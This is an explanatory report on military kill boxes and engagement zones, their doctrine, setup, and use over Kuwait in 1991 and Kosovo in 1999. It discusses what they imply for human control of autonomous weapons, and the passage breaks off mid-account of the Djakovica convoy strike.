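# Kill boxes and engagement zones: authorising strikes by area and time, and what this shows about human control of autonomous weapons

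## What are kill boxes and engagement zones?

A kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which military aircraft may attack surface targets for a set period without asking the headquarters that opened it to approve each one. Air defence units use similar areas in the sky, where a missile battery or fighter patrol may fire at incoming aircraft under standing rules. In this report, a "zone" is any such area in which a commander has authorised attacks in advance, and its "boundary" is its set limits on the ground, in height and in time.

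Suppose a two-seat fighter is circling behind the front with bombs aboard and no assigned target. An air controller sends the crew to a kill box that is ten nautical miles on a side and open until five o'clock. They find a line of trucks towing guns. They use the targeting camera to determine that the trucks belong to the enemy, check that no protected site is nearby, and attack. The headquarters that opened the box does not know about these trucks. After five o'clock, the crew would have to call someone before attacking them.

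*Joint Fire Support* (2019), the newest public edition of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, formally defines the kill box as a fire support coordination measure, which is a line or area on a map marking where forces may fire freely, must ask first or may not fire at all. Permissive measures remove the need to coordinate certain "fires" (the military term for the use of weapons against a target), while restrictive measures add a need to coordinate or forbid fire.

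A kill box is three-dimensional because planners normally combine a measure for the ground with a matching one for the air above. It is permissive because aircraft may make lethal attacks on surface targets inside it without checking again with the commander who established it and without a controller clearing each attack. It also restricts access, since friendly ground troops and aircraft with no part in the attack stay out. Their absence is much of the reason it is safe to attack without those checks.

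*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), written for officers confused by several rounds of changes, describes two types of kill box, blue and purple. A blue kill box is for air-to-surface fires only. A purple one combines them with artillery and rockets, usually by keeping the aircraft above one altitude and the shells below another. The article also records a discussion of whether the name "kill box" was too barbaric for official use, after which the specialists kept it. The detailed procedures for kill boxes are not public, because the Air Land Sea Application Center's manual, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), is restricted.

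The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that setting up a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area." Crews attacking targets in an open kill box must still follow their rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when and against whom they may use force. They must also follow international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict and which soldiers usually call the law of war. The Joint Chiefs give nearly the same warning for free-fire areas and two other permissive measures, so the drafters presumably expected people to misread them.

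### Who normally approves a strike

In a US operation, the joint force commander, who is in charge of the land, sea and air forces in the area, has the authority to attack targets. The commander may delegate this authority to subordinates, and sets the conditions through rules of engagement and special instructions. Planned targets go through a six-phase cycle in which staffs analyse them, rank them and assign weapons to them. This takes hours, days or longer, which is fast enough for a fixed target such as a bridge but too slow for guns that are on the move.

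For targets that turn up late, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have a quicker procedure called dynamic targeting, with the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It can take minutes, though much of the delay may come from work other than examining the target. Suppose a convoy of trucks is on ground where an army corps is fighting. In the part of the area nearest the troops, the land commander approves air strikes just before they happen, even those planned days earlier. The staff has to know where its own patrols are, whether its artillery is about to fire through the same airspace, whether another unit is already attacking the trucks, and whether anything nearby is on the no-strike list of protected people and places. This is manageable for one convoy, but when forty aircraft are overhead, strikes have to queue for approval. The Joint Chiefs concede that a high headquarters cannot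 keep up with everything happening in its area.

A kill box settles most of those questions in advance. According to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), its entire purpose is to represent coordination that has already taken place, so that crews can attack quickly. It cannot settle in advance what the crew is looking at, so an attack still requires positive identification, the required degree of certainty that an object is a lawful military target. The joint force commander sets that standard for each type of aircraft and mission. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a single crew may sometimes carry out every step from finding the target to assessing the damage, and also hold the authority to engage it.

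So the person who opens the kill box and the person who picks the target can be many miles and several hours apart. The person who opens the box knows the wider plan but has never seen the target, and the person who sees and picks it may know little about that plan.

### Close to friendly troops, and farther away

This applies to only one of the two main kinds of air attack on ground forces. Close air support is air action against enemy targets so near friendly troops that each attack has to be fitted around the troops' own fire and movement. A qualified controller, either on the ground or in another aircraft, does this and clears the pilot to release weapons. The process is deliberately slow because a bomb that lands slightly off target may hit the troops who requested it.

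Air interdiction means attacking the enemy's forces and supplies before they can reach the fight, far enough from friendly troops that each attack doesn't need to be coordinated with them. No controller clears each drop. Kill boxes exist to support interdiction, and Neuenswander and colleagues report that under the first official kill box manual, in 2005, interdiction became the only reason to send an aircraft to one. The imaginary crew above was flying airborne alert interdiction, a version in which aircraft take off without a planned target and look for targets in a designated area.

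The difference between the two depends on whether friendly troops are close enough to need that detailed coordination, not on a fixed distance. This is a judgement, and a fast advance can overturn it within the hour.

### The other lines and areas on the map

Kill boxes are used alongside older, simpler measures. The most important is the fire support coordination line, which a land commander draws across the area of operations, often near the maximum range of the army's own guns, beyond which aircraft do most of the destruction. The table gives the Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules for five of the measures.

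| Measure | What it permits | Who sets it | What still needs asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire support coordination line | Quick attack on targets of opportunity beyond the line | The land or amphibious force commander, after consulting the other commanders concerned | Short of the line, coordination with the commander who set it. Beyond it, coordination with any commander whom the attack affects |
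| Free-fire area | Fire into the area by any weapon system | The commander with authority over the area, usually at division level or higher | Nothing from the headquarters that set it |
| Kill box | Attack on surface targets by aircraft, and in a purple box by artillery and rockets too, with no controller | The component commander whom the attacks support, after consulting the others concerned | Nothing from the commander who set it, within the box's altitude and other limits |
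| Restrictive fire area | Fire that keeps within the stated restrictions | Normally a manoeuvre battalion or a higher headquarters | Any fire that would exceed the restrictions |
| No-fire area | No fire into the area and no effects inside it, apart from an emergency response to an enemy attacking from within | A unit of any size | Every mission, one at a time |

"Nothing" in the last column means that no further call to the headquarters that drew the area is required. The rules of engagement and the law of war still apply in every row.

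The Joint Chiefs class the coordination line as permissive, which refers to the area beyond it. Airmen tend to treat the line as a restriction because they may not attack on the near side without the land commander's agreement. A kill box on the near side lifts that restriction for one block of ground and a few hours, which is a large concession by the land commander.

A free-fire area is less restrictive than a kill box in one respect, because any weapon may fire into it. But it has no matching block of airspace, so it does not by itself keep aircraft out of the path of shells.

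Planners can also place one of these measures inside another. The Joint Chiefs expect staffs to turn the entries on the no-strike list and the list of restricted targets into measures on the map, and warn in their manual that civilians may die if staffs fail to do so. A hospital in the middle of a kill box should therefore have a no-fire area around it, and a kill box on a real map may contain many such areas.

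### Engagement zones in air defence

An air defence engagement zone is airspace in which one kind of weapon is assigned to engage air threats. In a fighter engagement zone this is fighter aircraft, and in a missile engagement zone it is missiles fired from the ground or from ships. The division keeps the two from wasting weapons on the same target or shooting at each other. How sure a unit must be before it fires depends on a standing order called the weapons control status. Under "free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, under "tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Some missile systems can carry out much of this process by themselves, which makes these zones the closest existing equivalent to an autonomous weapon confined to a set area. People also use "engagement zone" loosely for any area where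 aircraft hunt targets on the ground, but that is closer to a kill box and has different rules.

### Autonomous weapons, and the question they raise

No international body has an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the US definition rests on what the human operator does, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) includes the official definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. This includes a system that a person watches and can override, as long as it could proceed without that person.

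The wording dates from 2012. A rewrite in January 2023 removed "human" before "operator" but otherwise kept it, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the policy, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new text seems to have come out since.

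The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same definition. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, describes the mechanism in more detail. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it applies force when the readings fit a target profile. The profile is a general pattern, such as the radar signature or the speed and outline of a type of military vehicle. Because the profile describes a kind of object rather than a particular one, the user cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

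An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition, but a missile that locks on to a target somebody has already chosen does not. Most autonomous weapons in service today perform narrow tasks, such as shooting down incoming missiles, in places without civilians and with an operator who can step in. The ICRC sees those constraints loosening.

As with a kill box, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon with a boundary and a time limit decides where and when it may strike, but not which individual targets it hits. American policy already relies on such limits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires a weapon to break off its attack or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area the commander intended. The ICRC also wants binding limits on duration, area and type of target,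 as well as bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The ICRC's position demands a lot of the commander, who would have to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

In a kill box, the crew looks at the trucks before bombing them and may decide that they are civilian. If a target profile replaces the crew, the commander has set the area, the time and the type of target, but no person sees the target before the weapon hits it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people use "meaningful human control", "appropriate human judgment" and similar phrases interchangeably, so these terms do little to settle whether this is human control over the use of force. It is more useful to ask how much of the control in a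 kill box already comes from the boundary and how much comes from the crew.

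## How is a kill box set up, and what does it leave to the crew?

The officer who opens a kill box is normally the one whose battle the strikes will help. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this officer the supported component commander. The officer might command all the land forces in an operation, and acts on authority from the joint force commander. Before opening the box, the commander must consult superiors, subordinates, the commanders supplying the aircraft and anyone else the strikes would affect. Neuenswander and colleagues describe a kill box as an extension of support arrangements the joint force commander has already made, so a commander cannot use one to take over strikes that are someone else's responsibility.

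Suppose an army corps is about to cross a river. The enemy is bringing guns and ammunition forward along a single road, which runs through farmland and a village some way beyond the far bank. The land component commander wants aircraft to attack this traffic between one and five in the afternoon, while engineers build a bridge. The staff proposes a blue kill box, the type used only for air attack.

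The staff then calls the other headquarters. It asks the air component whether jets are available, the division at the river whether any of its scouts have already crossed, the artillery whether it plans to fire through that airspace, and special forces whether they have a team hiding beside the road. Any of these answers could shrink the box, move it or cancel the plan. Each headquarters answers once for the whole afternoon rather than for each truck.

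Because the current manual is restricted, some of the procedural detail below comes from FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III* (2025), a guide for players of a combat flight simulator. The guide fits what the Joint Chiefs have published, but its terms may differ from the current manual's.

### Drawing the edges

Planners usually draw a kill box along the lines of a worldwide grid called the Global Area Reference System. Each cell of the grid measures half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude. A cell contains four quadrants, and each quadrant contains nine "keypads", numbered like the buttons on a telephone. *Global Area Reference System (GARS)*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the US military, includes a diagram of this layout.

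A minute of latitude is about one nautical mile, or 1.85 kilometres, everywhere on Earth. A minute of longitude is the same length at the equator but gets shorter towards the poles, so the cells get narrower. Civil Air Patrol's *Global Area Reference System*, written for volunteers in the US Air Force's civilian auxiliary, gives the area of a cell at the equator as about 900 square nautical miles. The table adds the approximate dimensions at 45 degrees north or south, roughly the latitude of Milan or Minneapolis.

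| Unit | Size in minutes | At the equator (nautical miles) | At 45 degrees (nautical miles) | NGA's sample label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 30 by 30 | 30 by 30 | 30 by 21 | 006AG |
| Quadrant | 15 by 15 | 15 by 15 | 15 by 11 | 006AG3 |
| Keypad | 5 by 5 | 5 by 5 | 5 by 3.5 | 006AG39 |

The first three digits of a label count columns eastward from the 180th meridian, and the letters count rows northward from the South Pole. Much of the grid's appeal is that a pilot can read a seven-character label over the radio quickly and with little risk of error. Planners may also define a kill box by using a river or ridge as its edge, listing coordinates, or drawing a circle around a point.

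In the invented case, the staff picks one quadrant at 45 degrees north, about 550 square kilometres, with the road running down the middle. Leaving out the keypad that contains the village would give up several kilometres of open road on either side, because even a single keypad at that latitude covers about 60 square kilometres. So the staff keeps the whole quadrant and cuts a no-fire area out of it, a circle with a radius of two kilometres centred on the village crossroads. The circle takes up a little over 2% of the box.

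A no-fire area prohibits the effects of fire as well as fire itself, so a crew breaks the rule if its bomb lands a hundred metres outside the circle and throws fragments into it. The crew therefore has to leave a margin that depends on the weapon.

### Height, colour and time

Aircraft and artillery share a purple box. Planners commonly keep them apart by setting a minimum altitude for the aircraft and a "maximum ordinate" for the artillery, which is the highest point a shell may reach on its way to the target. They can also separate the two by time, or assign each a different part of the box. The Joint Chiefs consider interference most likely at fairly low altitude, near the guns and near where the shells land.

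A blue box has no artillery to separate from the aircraft, but it still needs a ceiling so that aircraft on other missions can fly over it. In the example, the box runs from the ground to 20,000 feet. According to FlyAndWire, kill boxes, including blue ones, do not restrict direct fire, such as a tank shooting at something its crew can see, though planners should watch for weapons on high ground that could fire across an aircraft's path.

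The colours have not meant the same thing everywhere. In 2008 US Forces Korea had its own version of the procedure, which stacked several layers over the same ground and used colours to show each layer's altitude rather than the weapons allowed in the box. Pilots arriving from another theatre had to learn the difference.

Most boxes have a start and an end time. Planners can also prepare a box "on order", drawing its edges but leaving the start time open until an event such as the first sighting of an enemy column. A planned box goes through the normal targeting process. Before using it, the staff checks again that the expected targets still matter and that friendly plans have not changed. If the need arises too late for that process, the staff can set up an immediate box using the quicker dynamic targeting procedure.

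### Publishing, opening and closing

The airspace part of the box needs separate approval. The request goes through the component headquarters to the airspace control authority, the officer who manages the joint force's use of airspace. That officer compares it with other requests and publishes the result in the airspace control order, which lists the airspace measures in force. Units receive this order both separately and as part of the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions.

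Fillman and DeFore recommended in 2022 that every kill box appear in the airspace control order or an update to it, because it is otherwise very hard to ensure that everyone involved knows about the box. In the opening phase of past large campaigns, headquarters updated the order as many as twelve times a day. At that rate, a new version comes out every two hours on average, so a four-hour box is still in effect after the order that announced it has been replaced. The 2022 manual also has options for when an unexpected target leaves no time for an update.

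The words for a box's status are easy to confuse. An established box counts as open until somebody closes or cancels it. "Closed" means that nobody may fire into the box without coordinating again, but aircraft may normally still fly through it. An open box is "active" if aircraft, including drones, are working inside it, and "cold" if none are. A jet could still enter an open, cold box and attack something there without asking the headquarters.

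Each box should also have a kill box coordinator, a role that dates from the 2009 edition of the manual. The coordinator keeps the aircraft in the box apart, directs them to targets and reports the damage. Aircraft not assigned to the box need the coordinator's agreement before they fly through it or drop anything into it.

If friendly troops have to enter the box, the headquarters should either put a no-fire area over them or cancel the box. If the troops need close air support, the headquarters should close the part of the box where they need it. The Joint Chiefs want such changes coordinated as early as possible. Once the order has gone out, operations staff are supposed to check that every affected unit has the new location and time, but a busy staff is more likely to skip this step than any other.

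### Who holds each decision

The Joint Chiefs write that crews may attack "without further coordination with the establishing commander". This means coordination with other forces, so crews must still positively identify targets.

A strike involves at least seven decisions, and the headquarters settles some of them much more fully than others.

| Decision | What commanders and staff settle in advance | What remains during the flight |
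|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other forces | Friendly troops and uninvolved aircraft stay out, and artillery stays out or keeps to its own altitudes | The crew stays within the limits and the coordinator separates the aircraft inside |
| Choice of target | The kinds of target that matter most | The crew or the coordinator picks the particular vehicles |
| Positive identification | The degree of certainty required | The crew judges whether this object meets it |
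| Estimate of civilian harm | No-fire areas, the no-strike list and any limits on acceptable harm | The crew looks for people and buildings near this target at this moment |
| Compliance with rules of engagement | The rules, and who may authorise an attack | The crew applies the rules, and asks for permission if someone else holds the authority |
| Weapon release | Which weapons the aircraft carries | The crew releases the weapon |
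| Calling off | The end time | The crew can break off, and the coordinator or headquarters can order it to stop |

FlyAndWire points out that opening a kill box does not by itself give anyone authority to engage. If the joint force commander has not delegated that authority to the crew, the crew must still call for permission to attack. The call is about the target, and the person answering it may have no connection to the headquarters that opened the box. Two kill boxes with identical limits can therefore leave their crews very different amounts of discretion, and the difference does not appear on the map.

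Under the U.S. Air Force's *Counterland*, last updated in October 2020, crews on airborne alert normally receive a list of priorities or similar guidance for choosing targets, either before take-off or by radio from a controller. When they fly in direct support of the land force, the priorities should be the land commander's. If the area is empty, they should be ready to move to a backup target.

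Estimating civilian harm is harder to divide between headquarters and crew. For a bridge on next week's target list, analysts can measure the exact coordinates and estimate the likely damage to surrounding buildings. They can then reduce that damage by changing the bomb, fuse, time of day, direction of attack or point of aim, all of which appear in the Joint Chiefs' manual. For a truck that nobody has found yet, analysts can mark the places they already know about, but the crew must do the rest in perhaps ten minutes, with the bombs already on the aircraft.

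U.S. Air Force doctrine acknowledges that this makes attacks less effective, because crews on scheduled missions have more time to study pictures of the target, have the fuse set to suit it and line up the attack. The doctrine accepts this loss only where speed matters more. The passage is about military effect, but a crew with less time to study the target also has less time to notice a house beside it.

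Artillery crews firing into a purple box usually cannot see the target, so somebody else, such as a forward observer or drone operator, has to identify it. The kill box saves them a round of coordination, but they still need that identification.

### The column of trucks

At 2.20 pm, a two-seat jet checks in with the coordinator of the invented box. The coordinator assigns it the northern half because two other jets are working in the south. The crew is told to prioritise guns, then ammunition, then fuel. The U.S. Air Force expects controllers to give crews the latest positions of friendly ground troops and special forces, and the current no-strike list. In this example, the positions and the list have not changed since take-off.

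At 2.35 the crew finds twelve trucks six kilometres from the edge of the no-fire area, driving south at about 30 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the trucks will reach the area in about twelve minutes.

Coordination takes one radio call. The crew tells the coordinator which vehicles it is looking at, so that the other jets do not attack them. The crew does not contact the land headquarters, which has already established that there are no scouts on the road and no shells on their way.

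The crew sees through the targeting camera that the first four trucks are towing howitzers. The other eight, a few hundred metres behind, are ordinary lorries with covered loads. Guns are at the top of the priority list, so the choice of target is simple. Suppose the rules for this operation require either a clear image of military equipment or confirmation from a second source. The howitzers meet that standard, but the lorries do not, even though they are on the same road.

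The crew then sees that the trucks are passing a farmhouse with a car outside, so it waits two minutes while the trucks travel another kilometre into open fields. It chooses the smaller of its two types of bomb and attacks along the line of the road, so that a bomb falling long or short will land on tarmac. The commander has authorised crews to engage military vehicles in open country but requires them to ask before attacking anything near buildings, so this crew would have needed permission only if it had attacked beside the farmhouse.

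The aircraft releases a laser-guided bomb, which steers towards a spot of laser light that the crew holds on the target. If a tractor pulled out onto the road while the bomb was falling, the crew could move the spot into an empty field and the bomb would follow, except in the last few seconds. No tractor appears, and the bomb hits the leading truck. The crew destroys the rest of the guns in two more passes.

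The eight lorries drive around the wreckage and keep going. The crew now has about six minutes. It can see people with bundles in the back of one lorry, who could be soldiers with their kit or a family with its belongings. It asks the coordinator for a second opinion, but the nearest drone with a better camera is twenty minutes away. Although the lorries are inside an open kill box, during its hours, and no headquarters has forbidden an attack there, the crew does not fire because it has not identified them.

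A few minutes later, the lorries cross into the no-fire area. Even if the crew identified them with certainty, it would now need the headquarters that set up the area to approve that specific mission. Nobody in the village is firing on friendly troops, so the emergency exception does not apply. The crew reports the lorries to the coordinator and goes back up the road.

Holding fire may have been a military mistake. If the lorries were carrying shells, other guns may fire them at the bridge that evening. The land commander will learn of both decisions from the same report, too late to change either. Review of the crew's judgement comes later. The Joint Chiefs require staff to track every allegation of civilian casualties and assess whether it is valid. The component that carried out the strike then examines credible allegations more closely, which can lead to a legal investigation.

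### When the map is out of date

Everyone in the example so far has had the same box on their screens, but for more than fifteen years the US military's main air planning software had no proper way to show a kill box.

Aircraft, artillery and headquarters exchange orders in a standard message format that all their computers can read. In 2005, the year of the first official kill box manual, the board that maintains the format created a code for kill boxes, KILLBX, by adding an X to an outdated code, KILLB. But the Theater Battle Management Core System, the program that produces the airspace control order, never adopted the version containing the new code. In 2007 the Air Force decided to replace the program and stopped paying for major upgrades. By 2022 the replacement had still not arrived, and airspace orders still used a 2004 format based on 2003 doctrine.

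The 2014 and 2018 manuals were written without knowledge of this. They told staffs to publish kill boxes in ways that the computers could not handle, and nobody tested the instructions on the systems in service. Units used local workarounds.

In 2020 the Army and Air Force doctrine centres wanted the manual to specify which kind of restricted operations zone (airspace reserved for a particular activity) should form the air portion of a kill box. While looking into this, the reviewers found that the KILLBX code was not available in the program. The two manuals' instructions therefore could not be carried out, and Fillman and DeFore call them "doctrinally correct, but tactically incorrect".

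The Air Land Sea Application Center, which writes the manual, then tested kill boxes in December 2021 on live systems from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, including the computer that the Army and Marines use to direct artillery. The testers worked out how to use the old format's vocabulary to build a box that would pass between systems and get the correct response from the artillery computer. The exact method is restricted. It was meant for the new manual, which the center issued in October 2022.

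This fixed how boxes were published, but the test confirmed that people at every level of the air-ground control system still had to track by hand whether a box was open and whether aircraft were in it. In the example, a gunner can see from the airspace order that a box exists from one o'clock to five. But the gunner can learn whether it is still open at ten past three only if somebody hears a message, writes it down and passes it on.

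Fillman and DeFore do not link any accident to the missing code. That is only mildly reassuring, because they also note that large-scale fighting that needs kill boxes has been intermittent. The manual has mostly changed in response to peacetime tests, exercises and technology. A procedure can stay broken for long if few people rely on it, and a local workaround may fail when units that have never worked together must share airspace.

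The consequences depend on who lacks the information. If an artillery unit does not have the box on its screen, it may fire through airspace where jets are circling. If a company of friendly troops advances faster than planned and crosses into the box at half past four, the crew above may not know. Crews in a kill box have reason to assume no friendly vehicles are on the ground, so they may read an ambiguous shape as hostile. A delayed closing message is especially dangerous because the box counts as open until the message arrives or the end time passes, which in this case is half an hour later.

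Civilians depend on the same updates and have less protection when the updates fail. Suppose the villagers, frightened by the explosions, leave at three o'clock and shelter in a school four kilometres to the north, outside the circle. The staff learns of this and draws a new no-fire area, which appears in the next airspace order, but the jet took off with the previous one. Its display shows the school's location as open country in the middle of an active kill box, and still shows the circle around the village, which is now empty. Unless someone reaches the crew by radio, only what they see through their camera can stop them from attacking vehicles parked outside the school.

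The Joint Chiefs require every component to report its own forces' positions so that they appear on the shared map, and a company that finds itself in a kill box can call its headquarters. The families in the school, by contrast, have no tracking device or radio link and don't know that the kill box exists, so their safety depends on a staff officer noticing that they have moved.

A crew that wrongly believes the box is closed does less harm than one that wrongly believes it is open. It will call before attacking and may lose the target while it waits. Crews who do not trust their maps can also call on every pass, but they would then be waiting for the approval that the kill box was supposed to make unnecessary.

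## How have kill boxes worked in combat?

Unlike the crew who studied the lorries in the invented example, pilots over Kuwait in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999 often had no good camera, no clear view and little time to study what was below them. The boundaries helped them reach the area quickly, but they then struggled to tell what they were looking at.

### Where the idea came from

Fillman and DeFore trace kill boxes to South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s, where planners drew a grid over the map to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, helicopters and artillery. Another common account credits the US Air Force in the late 1980s. Neither account cites a document from the time. The first is somewhat better sourced because it comes from the organisation that writes the kill box manual, but it is a passing remark in an article mostly about computers. Both could be true if the Air Force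 adopted a grid that planners in Korea and Germany were already using.

### Kuwait and southern Iraq, 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American planners divided Kuwait and southern Iraq into a grid of kill boxes. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994), a study by the RAND research institute for the Air Force, reports that each box measured 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude and that planners split it into quarters. (Neuenswander and colleagues print "30 degree", evidently a slip, because a box that tall would stretch for 1,800 nautical miles.) At Kuwait's latitude, a full box was about 30 by 26 nautical miles, about five times the size of the one in the river-crossing example.

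Staffs needed two days or more to plan a day's attacks, and in that time a target could move or be hidden by cloud. By the last weeks of the war, they were planning over a thousand attacks a day against the Iraqi army. Kill boxes helped with the delay. From the first week of the war, staffs could use the daily orders to assign a flight to a kill box instead of a particular target, so that its pilots could study one manageable piece of ground before take-off. Controllers could also redirect flights in the air. A controller who said "AF7 southeast" was sending pilots to the southeast quarter of box AF7 to search for a certain kind of activity.

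Who had to approve an attack depended on how far north the box was. South of 29°30′ north, where the fire support coordination line lay before the ground offensive, pilots needed the ground commander's permission, which they got through air controllers. In the next 60 nautical miles, from February onwards, pilots called killer scouts directed the attacks by day. Farther north, the leader of each flight chose the target, with updates from a radar aircraft. The southernmost boxes would not count as kill boxes under today's definition, because crews needed permission to attack.

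Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Day of the Killer Scouts* (1993), by a pilot who flew 27 of these missions, explains why the Air Force needed the scouts. On 3 February, a group of F-16 pilots returned from attacking the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite divisions. They had missed targets and felt certain they had bombed some empty revetments (earth-walled shelters for vehicles). Cloud had hidden the ground until they were already diving. Their target units looked just like the neighbouring ones, and so many other aircraft were due over the area that they had no time to circle for a second look. By the time the smoke cleared, the pilots were back above the cloud or dodging missiles.

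Brigadier General Buster Glosson, one of the officers running the air campaign, knew that the simplest remedy was to let the pilots fly lower, but he rejected it because the Iraqis would have shot down more of them. Instead, he borrowed an idea from the Vietnam War and sent experienced pilots in fast jets to find targets for the other pilots.

Two scouts arrived over a box about 15 minutes before the first attackers, with a list of the flights due and their planned targets. They checked whether each target was still there and looked for better ones. When an attacking flight called in, they either cleared it to attack its planned target or gave it a new one. Afterwards they went back to look at the damage. The scouts normally stayed between 15,000 and 30,000 feet and used binoculars to tell real vehicles from decoys. The airborne command post could not divert aircraft into the box without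 their permission. Their job was much like that of today's kill box coordinator.

On the first day the magazine describes, 120 fighters attacked under the scouts' direction in two hours, an average of one a minute. At that rate, the scouts must have done much of the searching before the attackers arrived. The pilot who dropped the bomb often relied on another pilot's identification of the target, which made the attack faster but meant that several flights could repeat one scout's mistake.

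Other crews identified targets by shooting at them. Pilots of the A-10, a slow ground-attack jet with a large cannon, sometimes fired a burst into a revetment when they could not tell whether it was occupied. According to Frostic, nothing visible happened if it was empty, flashes meant an armoured vehicle and an explosion meant a truck. This was a practical test against an army dug into open desert, but it would have been reckless in a populated area, even inside a kill box.

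### Did the 1991 boxes make attacks more effective?

Glosson, who had set up the scheme, said the scouts made the F-16 force three or four times as effective, but the surviving figures cannot confirm his estimate. The table compares two counts of Iraqi losses before the ground offensive. The first is from Army and Marine headquarters tables reproduced by Frostic, and the second is from a later summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

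| Equipment | Iraqi strength in Frostic | Losses by 23 February in Frostic | Losses in Air & Space Forces Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 4,922 | 1,772 (36%) | 1,688 (39%) |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 3,125 | 948 (30%) | 929 (32%) |
| Artillery | 3,256 | 1,474 (45%) | 1,452 (47%) |

The magazine gives lower losses but higher percentages, so it must have assumed a smaller Iraqi army. Intelligence agencies disagreed far more. On 21 February, the CIA told the president it could confirm only one-eighth of the kills the Army headquarters claimed.

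The Army's counting rules make it particularly hard to judge the scouts. According to Frostic, the Army credited a third of the verified kills by A-10s and half of those by F-111s, which dropped laser-guided bombs. It gave the F-16s no credit, although they flew 24% of the nearly 36,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) planned against Iraqi ground forces. The F-16s' cameras recorded the moment of release but generally not where the bomb landed.

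This may also distort the comparison between different parts of the front. The Army's count put Iraq's front-line divisions at 33% of their strength and the Republican Guard, farther back, at 66%. Attacks may have worked better near the border, where air controllers directed the A-10s. But the F-16s flew many of their missions farther back, so some of the difference may come from which aircraft's kills the Army counted.

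Even a correctly identified tank was hard to hit. F-16s mostly dropped unguided bombs from high altitude. Frostic estimates that under perfect conditions half of them would land within 90 to 140 feet of the aim point, which is good enough for a building but poor for a tank. Andrews, a colonel who studied the attacks on the Republican Guard, found that results improved markedly after the air command introduced six new tactics in a single week. These included the scouts but also the use of laser-guided bombs against individual tanks, so the improvement can't all be credited to better control of the boxes.

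The boxes helped keep aircraft apart, and no aircraft collided. Even so, many pilots told RAND that their greatest fear over Kuwait was colliding with another attack flight, and British crews flew with their lights on because they thought a collision was a greater danger than Iraqi gunfire.

### When the army moved

The boundaries became harder to manage when the ground offensive began, after six weeks of bombing a stationary army. Leading units could advance up to twenty miles in an hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so a jet that had taken off an hour earlier might find friendly tanks in its target area. Staffs had published a series of coordination lines in advance, but the troops often overran them. Controllers radioed the new positions to pilots, whose rule was not to drop bombs if in doubt. The scouts shifted to a 30-mile band just beyond the moving line, where they acted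 as a buffer between the troops and the aircraft searching freely for targets farther ahead.

Frostic argues from the friendly fire cases that crews now fire from so far away that they identify a vehicle mainly by its location, because they can barely make out its shape. In two of the four cases in which Air Force-controlled planes attacked moving coalition vehicles, the crews were uncertain of their own position. Frostic does not blame the kill boxes for these attacks. But if location is the main evidence that a vehicle is hostile, a boundary not only saves a radio call but also influences what the crew believes it is looking at. An error in the boundary or in the aircraft's position can then lead the crew to misidentify the target.

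### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, whose Serbian forces were driving Albanians out of Kosovo. NATO had no troops fighting on the ground there. Its aircraft hunted Serbian forces in the Kosovo Engagement Zone, which despite its name was closer to a kill box than to an air defence zone. A US Navy briefing slide, *Kosovo Engagement Zone (KEZ)*, describes the mission as armed reconnaissance against mobile and concealed targets of opportunity, with a restriction to 15,000 feet above the ground.

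Because there were no friendly troops in the area, the usual reason for coordinating each strike in detail did not apply. Civilians were still at risk, since they were on the same roads as the Serbian forces and often in the same kinds of vehicle. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) draws on 28 missions he flew as an A-10 pilot and airborne controller. He watched Serbian troops take civilian cars, which NATO's rules of engagement forbade him to attack, and drive them from village to village to expel the inhabitants.

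Controllers like Haun did much the same work as the scouts of 1991. *A-10 FACs over Kosovo* (Haun, 2003) reports that some 30 qualified A-10 pilots flew most of the controller missions over Kosovo and marked targets for aircraft from ten countries. Headquarters also had a part in approving targets. Predator drones sent video to the operations centre at Vicenza in Italy, which sped up approval, but commanders often diverted the drones to other work, such as watching refugees.

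On 8 April, a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles to Haun. He flew over and saw that it was a column of refugees. The radar could detect moving vehicles but not who was in them. Soon afterwards, a drone found three armoured vehicles nearby. Haun recognised them by eye and destroyed a self-propelled gun with a missile.

Haun returned to six of his strike sites in 2010 and asked local people what he had hit. Their accounts matched his reports wherever he had seen the target itself. They did not confirm that there had been armour in a barn he attacked, the only target he had inferred rather than seen. He had based that inference on heavy tracks leading from empty earthworks to the barn door. Haun concedes that his evidence is anecdotal and biased, since it comes from a few places near main roads and from a pilot whose aircraft and training were designed for this work.

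### The convoy near Djakovica

Six days after Haun recognised the refugees, other NATO pilots attacked a convoy near the town of Djakovica and killed about 70 to 75 people. A committee advising the prosecutor at the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reconstructed what happened but warned that the numbers of aircraft, bombs and even convoys were uncertain.

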